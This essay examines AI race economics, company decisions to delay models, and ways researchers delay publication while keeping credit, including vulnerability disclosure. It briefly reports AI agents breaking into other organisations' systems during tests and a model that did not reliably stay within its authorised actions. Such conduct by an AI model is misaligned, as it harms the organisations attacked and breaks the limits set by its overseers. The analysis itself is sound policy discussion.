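In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tried to quantify how a commercial prize affects the speed of AI development. His model starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Going slower gives safety research time to catch up. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the future business of all three. If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins the prize. Arriving early improves a lab's chances, but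 a lab that is a year ahead of two tied rivals still wins just 55 percent of the time.

Gan compares this race with a common rule under which all three labs spend the same share on capability research, set at the level that is best for them jointly. The racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, compared with 69 months and 6 percent under the common rule.

The labs race so fast for two reasons. One is the contest for the prize. The other is that each lab counts only a third of the danger it creates, since the rest falls on its rivals. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, on a scale where 0.12 means a probability of about 11 percent. Labs under the common rule would accept another month of delay if it lowered this hazard by 0.0025, enough to make up for receiving their profits later. A racing lab accepts the month only if the hazard falls by at least

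N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π = 3 × 0.0025 + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.0825

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much arriving early helps a lab win, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. The contest accounts for 7.5% of the total.

The share of the danger due to the contest depends on which cause Gan removes first, because the contest and each lab's failure to count all the danger it creates strengthen each other. If he removes the contest first, the probability of catastrophe drops from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If he first makes each lab count all the danger it creates, the probability drops to 33 percent, and the contest accounts for the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The average of the two orders is 65 percent. When he starts from a 25 percent probability of catastrophe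 instead of 75, the average is 44 percent.

These percentages illustrate the model and are not estimates for real labs. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumed that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that result. If the whole period lasts less than about 13 months, no strength of contest can produce it.

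In the model, the size of the prize matters a great deal. If the prize were two-thirds smaller and nothing else changed, racing labs would devote 8 percent of their computing power to capability research instead of 50 percent, and the probability of catastrophe would fall to 49 percent. So if prestige made up a substantial part of the prize, it could have a large effect even in a mainly commercial race.

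One remedy that Gan considers would probably weaken the commercial motive to race more than the desire for prestige. If every lab published its capability findings at once, no lab could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace set by the common rule. That would remove a commercial advantage, but scientists establish that they were first by publishing, so a lab that wanted credit for a discovery would still have a reason to hurry.

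### When rivals hold back

Competing firms may also restrain themselves without a rule. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", meaning slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of other companies voiced support. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied when two firms that care only about profit would slow down voluntarily.

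Each firm in their model can change its speed at any time, from 0 for a pause to 1 for full speed. Safety advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. A disaster is possible only when the leading firm's capability exceeds the level safety has reached, and it ends both firms' profits for good. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

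The outcome depends on how dangerous it is to run ahead of safety. If the danger is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a joint slowdown, because either would earn more by racing. If it is above (1 − g)α, it no longer makes sense for both to race all the time. Between these limits, they may race or slow down, depending on what each expects the other to do. For example, with g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1.

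Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with these values and a danger of 0.9. Both firms would be better off if they both slowed down. But if the leader slows for a while and its rival never does, the leader gives up its lead and earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had kept racing. Slowing down benefits a firm only if its rival slows down too, and a firm can encourage this by threatening to race forever if the other breaks the pattern.

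Prestige would make this harder. If prestige depends only on who is ahead, one firm's gain is the other's loss, and prestige adds the same amount to α and β. Adding 1 to each in the example leaves the lower limit at 0.5 and raises the upper limit to 1.5. The firms could still pace themselves at the same levels of danger as before, but they could also remain stuck in a race at levels that would otherwise have made at least one of them slow down.

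Hidden progress also makes restraint harder. Companies often have more capable models than the ones they release, so a firm that races secretly can build a lead before its rival notices and responds. Fudenberg and Koh find that, at intermediate levels of danger, restraint may last only if the delay between development and release is short enough.

Armstrong and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about information. In their model, however, teams choose a level of safety once and cannot react to one another, so knowing that a rival is close can only tempt a team to cut corners. When firms can respond, the same knowledge lets them catch a rival that cheats. Real companies respond to one another, so Fudenberg and Koh's model seems closer to their situation, at least while the race lasts long enough for a response to matter.

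### If one lab slows down alone

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are fairly optimistic that if one lab credibly commits to slowing down, its rivals will slow down too, which can leave everyone better off. Gan finds a weaker effect. When one of the three labs in his model cuts its capability research almost to nothing, the others reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about 27 percent of the improvement that a common rule would bring. If the prize were smaller, rivals might respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up.

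A country that leads may also end up pausing alone. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues modelled two states that could either race towards superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, or pause (*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, 2026). They assumed that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. In their model, the winner's advantage depends on how hostile the states are, how quickly the technology brings military power, and how much the loser also benefits.

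In one paper's model of an AI race between two states, both pause out of self-interest if they fear a catastrophe enough, and both race if neither does, especially when they are nearly level. But a state with a large lead may pause while the one behind keeps going, because the leader's advantage lets it be careful and the follower sees its only chance to overtake. Two of the paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and the conclusion that a pause can be rational suits that campaign. In the model, however, a leader's restraint can also tempt the other side to race.

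## What does an AI company gain or lose by waiting?

In most models of the AI race, a company that waits falls behind its rivals. Real companies can also lose users and staff by waiting, or gain trust and publicity. Several companies have held back finished AI models since 2019, and in 2026 some also postponed training new ones.

### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later called it arguably the first language model that could consistently write coherent paragraphs, in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. OpenAI released a small version but withheld the largest, which had 1.5 billion adjustable numbers, because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

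Some researchers praised OpenAI for practising caution before models became truly dangerous. Others complained that it was exaggerating the danger for publicity, and that nobody could test its claims without the model. Headlines about an AI "too dangerous to release" made OpenAI better known.

The delay did not stop others from copying the model. In August two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own version, which they said took about $50,000 of computing. But Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who had also announced a copy, decided not to release it after talking to OpenAI's staff. He did not want to undermine a habit of caution that might matter more later.

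OpenAI used the nine months in which it held back the full GPT-2 model to study the risks with outside researchers. A group at Cornell University found that readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest version. OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse, which may mean that the danger was small or that the delay helped. OpenAI received a lot of attention and gave up very little, since GPT-2 had no paying customers.

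### The chatbots of 2022

Google had much more to lose. It described a chatbot called Meena in January 2020 and a better one, LaMDA, in May 2021, but did not offer either as a product. Two engineers who had built Meena, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, wanted to release it, and left in 2021 to found Character.AI, a chatbot company.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it had an estimated 100 million users two months later. In December CNBC reported that Google's executives had told staff that wrong answers could damage Google's reputation more than a start-up's. In February 2023 Google hurriedly announced its own chatbot, Bard, with an advertisement that showed Bard making a mistake about a space telescope. Shares in Google's parent company fell almost 8 percent in a day, reducing its market value by about $100 billion.

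Google waited partly out of restraint and partly to protect its profitable search business. It lost two leading engineers as a result, along with the credit for the first hugely popular chatbot. When it then hurried, it damaged the reputation it had been trying to protect. The losses were not permanent. In 2024 Google brought back one of the engineers, Noam Shazeer, in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion, and by late 2025 its Gemini app had more than 650 million monthly users.

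*Time* reported in 2024 that Anthropic had finished training a version of its chatbot, Claude, by the summer of 2022 and kept it for safety research, partly because Dario Amodei feared that releasing it would start a race. The release of ChatGPT started one a few months later, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

By waiting, Anthropic gave up the chance to release the first famous chatbot, and the world gained a few months at most, because OpenAI was working on ChatGPT anyway. Publicity does not explain the decision well, since the public did not hear about it at the time. Coming second did not ruin Anthropic. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company's share offering in November 2026 raised $81 billion, a record for an initial offering.

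### Claude Mythos and the dropped pledge

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not make its models safe enough, but it dropped this pledge in February 2026. In the new policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic argues that if one company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This argument from replaceability is much weaker for a company with a clear lead.

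Anthropic planned to release Claude Mythos in February but held it back because it worried that people would use it for cyberattacks. On 7 April it revealed that the model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, and gave a preview version only to selected organisations. Broader access followed in June. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Amodei later defended the four-month delay. Anthropic delayed the release after abandoning a promise to wait, so a company's written policy is an unreliable guide to what it will do.

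Amodei estimated that Anthropic had probably lost a significant part of its several-month lead because of the delay. He gave no figure for lost sales. The April announcement also brought Anthropic a great deal of attention and, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, jolted the Trump administration into acting as a gatekeeper for the industry.

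A company loses less prestige by withholding a model than it did in 2022. Alpöge used an unreleased version of Claude for his Riemann proof, and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes model was also unreleased. Each company got credit for what its model could do without releasing it. A company can also keep using an unreleased model for its own research, so it may lose sales without falling behind. It gives up more by postponing training, because it then has no new model to show or use.

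### The pauses after the summer's incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. In August OpenAI said it had paused some of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until the end of the month. Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and paused its riskier training for several weeks. Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that most of that training had resumed by 1 September. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic was the second of the leading labs to reveal such a pause.

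OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in late September after another incident. The *Wall Street Journal* then reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

Outsiders can infer less about a company's values from these pauses than from the Mythos delay. Even a company that cared only about profit would stop to fix the problem after a public accident, since another accident could bring lawsuits and drive away customers. Giving up the release of GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost more than the short training pauses, but OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra, and nobody has published an estimate of the lost revenue.

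### Calls to slow down together

That summer, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It urged the American government to support an international system that could slow AI development, and said competition was too intense for any company to slow down alone. Signing carried little risk for OpenAI's staff, since Sam Altman said the company had helped with the wording.

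A company can also lose staff by refusing to wait. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September, before his shares in the company had vested, according to NDTV. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes his complaint that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly.

In 2023, Amodei saw little point in a pause, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He gives two reasons for changing his mind in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he feared that a more capable group of agents could turn an incident like July's into a catastrophe. He now argues that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

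He proposed three steps. Companies would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with government help where competition law stood in the way. Finally, democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

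Altman agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already proposed his own gate for advanced models in July. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* reports that Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, said alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend, could limit how fast Meta made its models more powerful.

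Most of these replies require no immediate sacrifice, because nobody has to slow down until there is an agreement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already said that the United States could not pause because China would not. Anthropic had made a similar conditional call in June, and *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, said it "reads a lot like lip service". The commitment to evaluators was more meaningful, because companies could carry it out alone and others could see whether they did.

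### A delay in training

On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. She cited more than two dozen anonymous sources. Some wanted to keep such models inside the companies, while others wanted to stop training new ones. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and said the company had delayed training a recent model.

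Amodei wrote on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The company wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment. According to Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?*, Amodei said that no particular incident had caused the delay, and that it could last longer if the work was not finished by January.

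Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to safety and security work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* adds that the company postponed the release of some models and the full internal use of another. For 14 days after training a new frontier model, Anthropic would not use it to make later models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier lab to wait 60 to 90 days.

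The table compares these delays.

| Delay | What the company gave up | What it gained | Did others use the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February–November 2019 | Very little, since it had no customers | Wide attention, time for research | Two graduates published a copy after six months |
| Google's chatbots, 2020–23 | First place and two engineers | Protection from public mistakes until 2023 | OpenAI released ChatGPT |
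| Claude, 2022–23 | A chance at the first famous chatbot | Time for safety research | OpenAI released ChatGPT |
| Claude Mythos, February–June 2026 | Part of its lead, by Amodei's estimate | Better safeguards, attention | Unclear |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, from September 2026 | Sales of unknown value | Less risk of another incident | Google released Gemini 4 models |
| Next Claude, from November 2026 | At least six weeks of training time | Time for safety work, publicity | Too early to tell |

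### Does restraint earn prestige?

Amodei thinks restraint helps a company hire. When new employees tell him they chose Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few people have done this. He calls this a "race to the top" and reports similar effects on customers and the media.

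This is a plausible way for restraint to earn prestige and spread, but the evidence comes from the head of the company that benefits. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its values, so rival companies may overestimate how much those values matter to applicants.

OpenAI also won some praise for giving up an advantage. On 22 November, Pachocki published internal measurements of how well OpenAI's models predict text, and acknowledged that they would show competitors where the company stood. He hoped such figures would help companies agree on a pace. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo thanked the company and said it had shared more than Anthropic did. His comparison suggests that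 companies can compete for this kind of credit too.

But the praise is far from universal. Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the two companies' pledges had unsettled some of their start-up customers. Protesters have also gathered outside Anthropic, and a coalition organised by the non-profit Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic is not a safe lab.

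### Or does it advertise the product?

When a company warns that a model is too dangerous to release, it also tells customers and investors that the model is very capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post by a programmer, traces this pattern from GPT-2, built by a research team that Amodei led, to the November delay. It notes that Anthropic released a new model ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, and that the second essay came eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading.

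The writer admits he cannot prove that anyone planned this timing, and some overlap is likely by chance. If a company has ten product launches or financing events at random times in a year, an unrelated announcement has a nearly even chance of falling within eleven days of one.

David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, offered other selfish motives in a post of 13 September, quoted at length in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI could be sued if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack, and that customers prefer predictable models. He also suspected that the companies wanted rules that would hold back their competitors. He wrote that if they thought their models were too dangerous, they should slow down without asking permission, which would earn them goodwill.

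Sacks belongs to an administration that opposes most AI regulation, so he has his own reasons to doubt the companies' motives. Some people who favour regulation share some of his suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he observes that when Amodei called for everyone to slow down, Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

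It is uncertain whether a slowdown would help a company sell its shares. Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* noted that slower development could save Anthropic billions of dollars in training costs but also let rivals catch up. If the leader slowed down alone, others would have a chance to overtake it, but a joint slowdown would help it keep its position. Self-interest therefore explains Amodei's September call for common limits better than the November delay.

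### What would tell the two explanations apart?

Outsiders can learn something about a company's motives from a delay only if the delay costs the company more than the resulting publicity is worth. Suppose waiting costs a company $5 million in lost profit and brings publicity worth $3 million. A company that cares only about profit would not wait, so a company that waits must care about something else. If the publicity is worth $6 million, both kinds of company would wait, and outsiders could not tell them apart. Whatever the motive, the public can benefit if the company uses the time to make its models safer.

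By this standard, Anthropic's secret delay of 2022 is the most convincing, because it brought no publicity at the time, and the GPT-2 delay is the least. The November delay is harder to judge. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it by waiting that long. The loss may be greater if research has sped up. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that AI was making research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast.

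Anthropic kept working on a smaller scale and released new products on 9 November. Any lost sales will come later, if the delay pushes back the release of its next model. Tech Trenches reports that its shares rose about 7 percent on the day of the second essay, though index funds were also due to buy them that day. The shares had fallen below their offering price on the morning of Mills's article about unreleased models, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. That fall suggests that calling a model "too dangerous to release" doesn't reliably attract investors, but two days of share prices are weak evidence either way.

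Amodei gives a longer list of costly choices, including Anthropic's refusal to sell to companies controlled from China. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, responds with his own list, which includes the dropped pledge and deals for $500 billion of computing power. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's choices were expensive but thinks circumstances forced some of them.

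Outside checks would help more than lists the two sides draw up. Only Anthropic knows when it had planned to begin pretraining and when it will begin. The best support for its account is the prospectus it filed with regulators on 26 October, in which it told investors that it had recently delayed pretraining by more than a month. Lying in a prospectus is illegal, so even Tech Trenches believes that the company postponed something. Nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed that it keeps to the 14-day rule. The rule also exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research.

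Embedded evaluators could check both. METR worked inside Anthropic from August to October, but Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sacks also disputes METR's independence, claiming it has close ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. If evaluators verified them, figures like Pachocki's could show whether a company's pretraining has slowed. But those figures would not include improvements from later stages of training, so a company could delay pretraining and still make its models more capable.

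Lobbying is another test of whether a company wants outside limits, because a company that does should support them even when few people are watching. A bill that Anthropic had privately promoted in Congress became public in October. According to Tech Trenches, it would have let the government ask a court to stop a model only if there was an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. It would also have overridden some state rules. Amodei's November proposals were much stricter. The New York politician Alex Bores accused OpenAI of trying to weaken state plans for mandatory outside audits while it warned about the dangers of AI.

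Rivals' behaviour is the hardest evidence to interpret. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article on the partisan website Freedom Bunker. Google must have trained most of them before it could have known of Anthropic's delay, so the releases do not show that it took advantage of the delay. If a rival sped up after learning of the delay, that would be clearer evidence. It would also make Anthropic's sacrifice more convincing but less useful, because the most capable AI would then come from a company that had not waited.

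### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's charter promises to help a safer rival that is close to building AGI. This promise is more demanding than any of the delays above, because a company that postpones a model can still hope to be first later. The charter suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", and left the details to case-by-case agreements.

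OpenAI has not publicly invoked its promise to stop competing, although by September 2026 some of its leaders were talking about AGI arriving. If AGI is that close, Anthropic could plausibly meet the two-year condition. But OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values and takes safety seriously enough, and the promise does not apply if OpenAI expects to build AGI first. An agreement to stop competing might also break competition law.

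On 30 November, the day of Amodei's second essay, OpenAI said that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked other frontier labs to make the same commitment. According to Tech Trenches, the statement set no measurable threshold and named nobody to enforce it. Unlike OpenAI's charter, the commitment would not require OpenAI to help a rival finish first.

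## Can researchers delay publication and keep the credit?

A company can earn credit for an AI model without releasing it, but a scientist who delays a paper may find that someone else publishes first. For about four hundred years, researchers have tried to reduce this risk by recording the date of a discovery without disclosing what they found.

### Anagrams and sealed notes

In the summer of 1610, Galileo saw through his telescope that Saturn seemed to have a smaller body on either side. He wasn't ready to announce this, so he sent a string of 37 jumbled letters to Prague, where the astronomer Johannes Kepler worked. In November he gave the solution, a Latin sentence meaning "I have observed the highest planet to be triple". (He had seen Saturn's rings without recognising them.)

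Kepler had meanwhile rearranged the same 37 letters into a different solution, a greeting to two moons of Mars. An anagram therefore doesn't tie its author to one claim. A dishonest author could wait to see what others discovered, then look for a rearrangement that describes it.

The English scientist Robert Hooke printed a 14-letter anagram in 1676. Two years later he revealed that it stood for *ut tensio, sic vis* ("as the extension, so the force"), the law that a spring stretches in proportion to the force on it. Hooke said he had known the law for about eighteen years, but the anagram was evidence for only the last two of those years.

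From the eighteenth century, the French Academy of Sciences offered a safer method. Researchers could submit a sealed note, which the Academy dated and kept unopened until they asked for it. The chemist Antoine Lavoisier deposited one in November 1772 about his finding that sulphur and phosphorus gain weight when they burn. He later explained that he was young and eager for glory, and wanted to secure his ownership of the discovery.

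A note can also stay sealed too long to secure full credit. In February 1940 Wolfgang Doeblin, a mathematician serving in the French army, sent the Academy a sealed note on random motion. He killed himself that June as German troops closed in. When the Academy opened the note in 2000, mathematicians found that he had anticipated part of the calculus of random processes that Kiyosi Itô developed in Japan in the 1940s. Historians now credit Doeblin, but the best-known formula in the subject is usually named only after Itô.

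### Digital fingerprints

Today an author can use a hash function instead of an academy. The function turns a file of any length into a short string called a hash, which is 64 characters long for SHA-256, a common hash function. Even a tiny change to the text gives an unrelated hash. For example, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from its hash.

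To record a manuscript M, the author picks a long random string R, joins it to the end of the manuscript, and publishes

F = SHA-256(M + R)

When she is ready, she releases M and R. Anyone can then run the same function and check that the result is F.

The random string R stops rivals from guessing the secret. Suppose the secret is a line naming which of a million compounds kills a parasite. Without R, a rival could hash all million possible lines in under a second and see which one matches the published hash. If R is 256 random bits, each line has about 10⁷⁷ possible versions, far too many to try.

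To cheat, the author would need two manuscripts with the same hash. Finding a pair would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or more than ten trillion years on a machine that made a billion billion attempts a second. This protection lasts only until someone finds a weakness in the function. In 2007 Marc Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger showed that an older function, MD5, was no longer safe. They published an MD5 hash of their prediction for the next American presidential election, after preparing twelve documents with that same hash, each naming a different winner.

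A hash proves that a text existed by the day the hash became public, but not that the text is right, that nobody else had the same result, or that the person who published the hash wrote the text. The date is only as reliable as the place where the hash appeared, so the hash should be published somewhere the author cannot alter later, such as a newspaper or a public archive. An author could also publish hashes of ten contradictory conjectures and reveal only the one that turned out to be true. Readers can catch this only if they can see how many hashes the author has published without revealing the texts.

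A hash would have done little for Buckmaster and Alpöge. It would have proved the date of their Euler result, but OpenAI does not dispute that they had it first. They lost their head start on Navier–Stokes, which a hash could not have protected.

### How security researchers delay publication

Computer security has the most developed system for delaying publication without losing credit. Under a practice called coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a vulnerability (a software flaw that an attacker could exploit) reports it privately to the company or open-source maintainers responsible for the software. They get a set period to write a patch. When the details come out, the public notice usually names the finder.

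People who find a flaw can delay publication without losing credit because their private report establishes who was first. As with Breit's wartime committee, someone other than the author holds a dated copy, and everyone expects publication to follow. Companies that pay for reports generally pay only the first person to report each flaw, so finders still have a reason to report quickly. Quick reports also help the public because the people who can fix the flaw learn of it sooner.

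The deadline pushes companies to fix flaws they might otherwise leave alone. Project Zero, a team of security researchers at Google, made 90 days the standard. Willis (2025) announced in July that the team would also reveal, about a week after reporting each flaw, which product was affected and when the deadline would expire, while keeping the details of the flaw secret.

Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* list lets outsiders see who misses the deadline. On 3 November 2026, it included six unfixed flaws past their deadlines, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products.

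Anthropic uses hashes for the same purpose. Its Claude models search open-source software for vulnerabilities, and it publishes a hash of each finding in a public ledger. *About this dashboard* explains that each hash covers the project, the location of the flaw, a technical description and the steps to reproduce it. Anthropic reveals these details once the disclosure period ends, and anyone can then check them against the hash. The listed contents include no random string, but a rival could hardly guess a long technical report word for word. Anthropic keeps every hash in the ledger, even if it withdraws the finding, so it cannot hide its mistakes by deleting them.

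The weak point is the date, which Anthropic takes from its own records. Anthropic acknowledges that this "date committed" may be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash, so an outsider who wants proof has to rely on the day someone else first saw or saved the hash.

A ledger also cannot force anyone to publish on time. About three weeks after the ledger launched, the security company VulnCheck complained that ten findings had passed Anthropic's 90-day deadline without Anthropic revealing them. VulnCheck could make this complaint only because the ledger was public.

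### Why AI is shortening the deadlines

A 90-day wait is reasonable if nobody else is likely to find the flaw in the meantime. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how the security researcher Himanshu Anand came to doubt that assumption. In April 2026 he reported a flaw that let people get goods from an online store for free, and learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. That is about one report every four days, not counting anyone who found the flaw and kept quiet to exploit it.

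Another researcher, Hyunwoo Kim, agreed with distributors of the Linux operating system to keep a flaw secret for five days. Others who had independently found the same type of flaw published it within hours, before any distributor had a patch ready.

Attackers can also learn from the patch. Anand compared versions of React, a widely used tool for building websites, from before and after a security patch, and built a working attack in 30 minutes with a language model's help. This used to take experienced engineers days. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's similar argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into an attack. Open-source projects are especially exposed because they write their patches in public.

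In November 2026 Project Zero and Anthropic both announced shorter disclosure deadlines. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives the company's new deadlines, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* compares them with Google's.

| Who reports the flaw | Deadline in late 2026 | New deadline | Further change |
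|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, critical or high severity | 90 days | 30 days from 1 January 2027 | None announced |
| Anthropic, other flaws | 90 days | 45 days from 1 January 2027 | None announced |
| Google Project Zero, any severity | 90 days | 60 days from 2 February 2027 | 30 days from 3 January 2028 |

Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic aims to publish after seven days if attackers are already using a flaw. Maintainers who are making progress on a fix can ask for seven more days in that case, or 14 more for an ordinary flaw. After a patch comes out, Anthropic normally waits 30 days before publishing full technical details, so that people have time to install the patch.

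Many vendors will struggle to meet these deadlines. Only 19 of the 57 resolved reports on Project Zero's November list had taken 30 days or less. FreeType, a small open-source project, fixed its flaws within four days, while Samsung often took more than 70. Vendors may work faster under a shorter deadline, since the old one gave them little reason to finish early. But the security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* that maintainers will eventually "just burn out and give up".

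Maintainers now receive far more security reports than before. The team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the traffic on the internet, used to get about nine security messages a month and now gets roughly 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. By 2 November Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629. Some of those reports were recent, but the size of the backlog suggests that patching has become the bottleneck. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes OpenAI's five-stage plan for handling such reports, under which maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

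When many people can find the same flaw with the same tool, finding it first deserves less credit. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, complained of "enormous duplication" on the project's security mailing list. According to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026), he told people to write a patch if they wanted to add value. The cURL project stopped paying for reports, hoping to deter people who sent worthless ones for money. Its lead developer expected the best researchers to keep reporting. But Shubham Shah, an experienced researcher, said he could not see himself continuing to report his best work to programmes that failed to tell him apart from people with no track record.

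### Credit for finishing second

Scoop protection also makes waiting safer, but by giving credit to the team that publishes second. *The importance of being second* (2018) announced that the journal *PLOS Biology* would let scientists submit a paper up to six months after a rival's paper or preprint reported the same result. The second paper must still meet the journal's usual standards, and the editors hoped that scientists would use the time to strengthen it. The editors argued that two teams who reach a result independently make it more believable, at no extra cost.

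The journal published Jacob Corn's paper after Jin-Soo Kim's team had scooped him. In *Sometimes you're the scooper, and sometimes you get scooped*, Kim welcomed the decision and described how much it still hurt to have been scooped himself. He wrote that a scientist can send a rejected paper to another journal but most likely gets no second chance after a scoop.

It matters when a journal's protection against scooping begins. Hill and Stein found that leading journals rarely, if ever, accepted a structural-biology paper submitted after a rival had published. The scooped papers they did accept were already far along in review when the rival published. In *Strength in numbers* (2020), the editors of *Nature Communications* promised to disregard competing work that appears while a paper is under review or revision. This protects teams that have already submitted, whereas *PLOS Biology*'s policy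 also protects teams that are still working.

Machine-learning conferences have similar rules because so many researchers post preprints on the same ideas. For its 2025 conference, NeurIPS told reviewers not to reject a paper based on a comparison with work that appeared online after 1 March, about two and a half months before the submission deadline. It still expected authors to cite that work. ICLR, another large conference, has used a period of about four months. A second paper can be accepted under these rules, but readers can still give most of the credit to the first.

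In *Priority of discovery in the life sciences* (2016), the biologists Ronald Vale and Anthony Hyman proposed a more basic change. They divided earning priority into disclosure, when a scientist makes a result public, and validation, when others judge whether it is right and important. Biologists usually do both through a journal, so an author can lose priority because an editor is slow or mistaken. For example, Virginijus Siksnys submitted a paper on the gene-editing tool CRISPR in April 2012. One journal rejected it after six days, and another published it in September. Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna submitted theirs in June, had it published that month, and later won a Nobel Prize.

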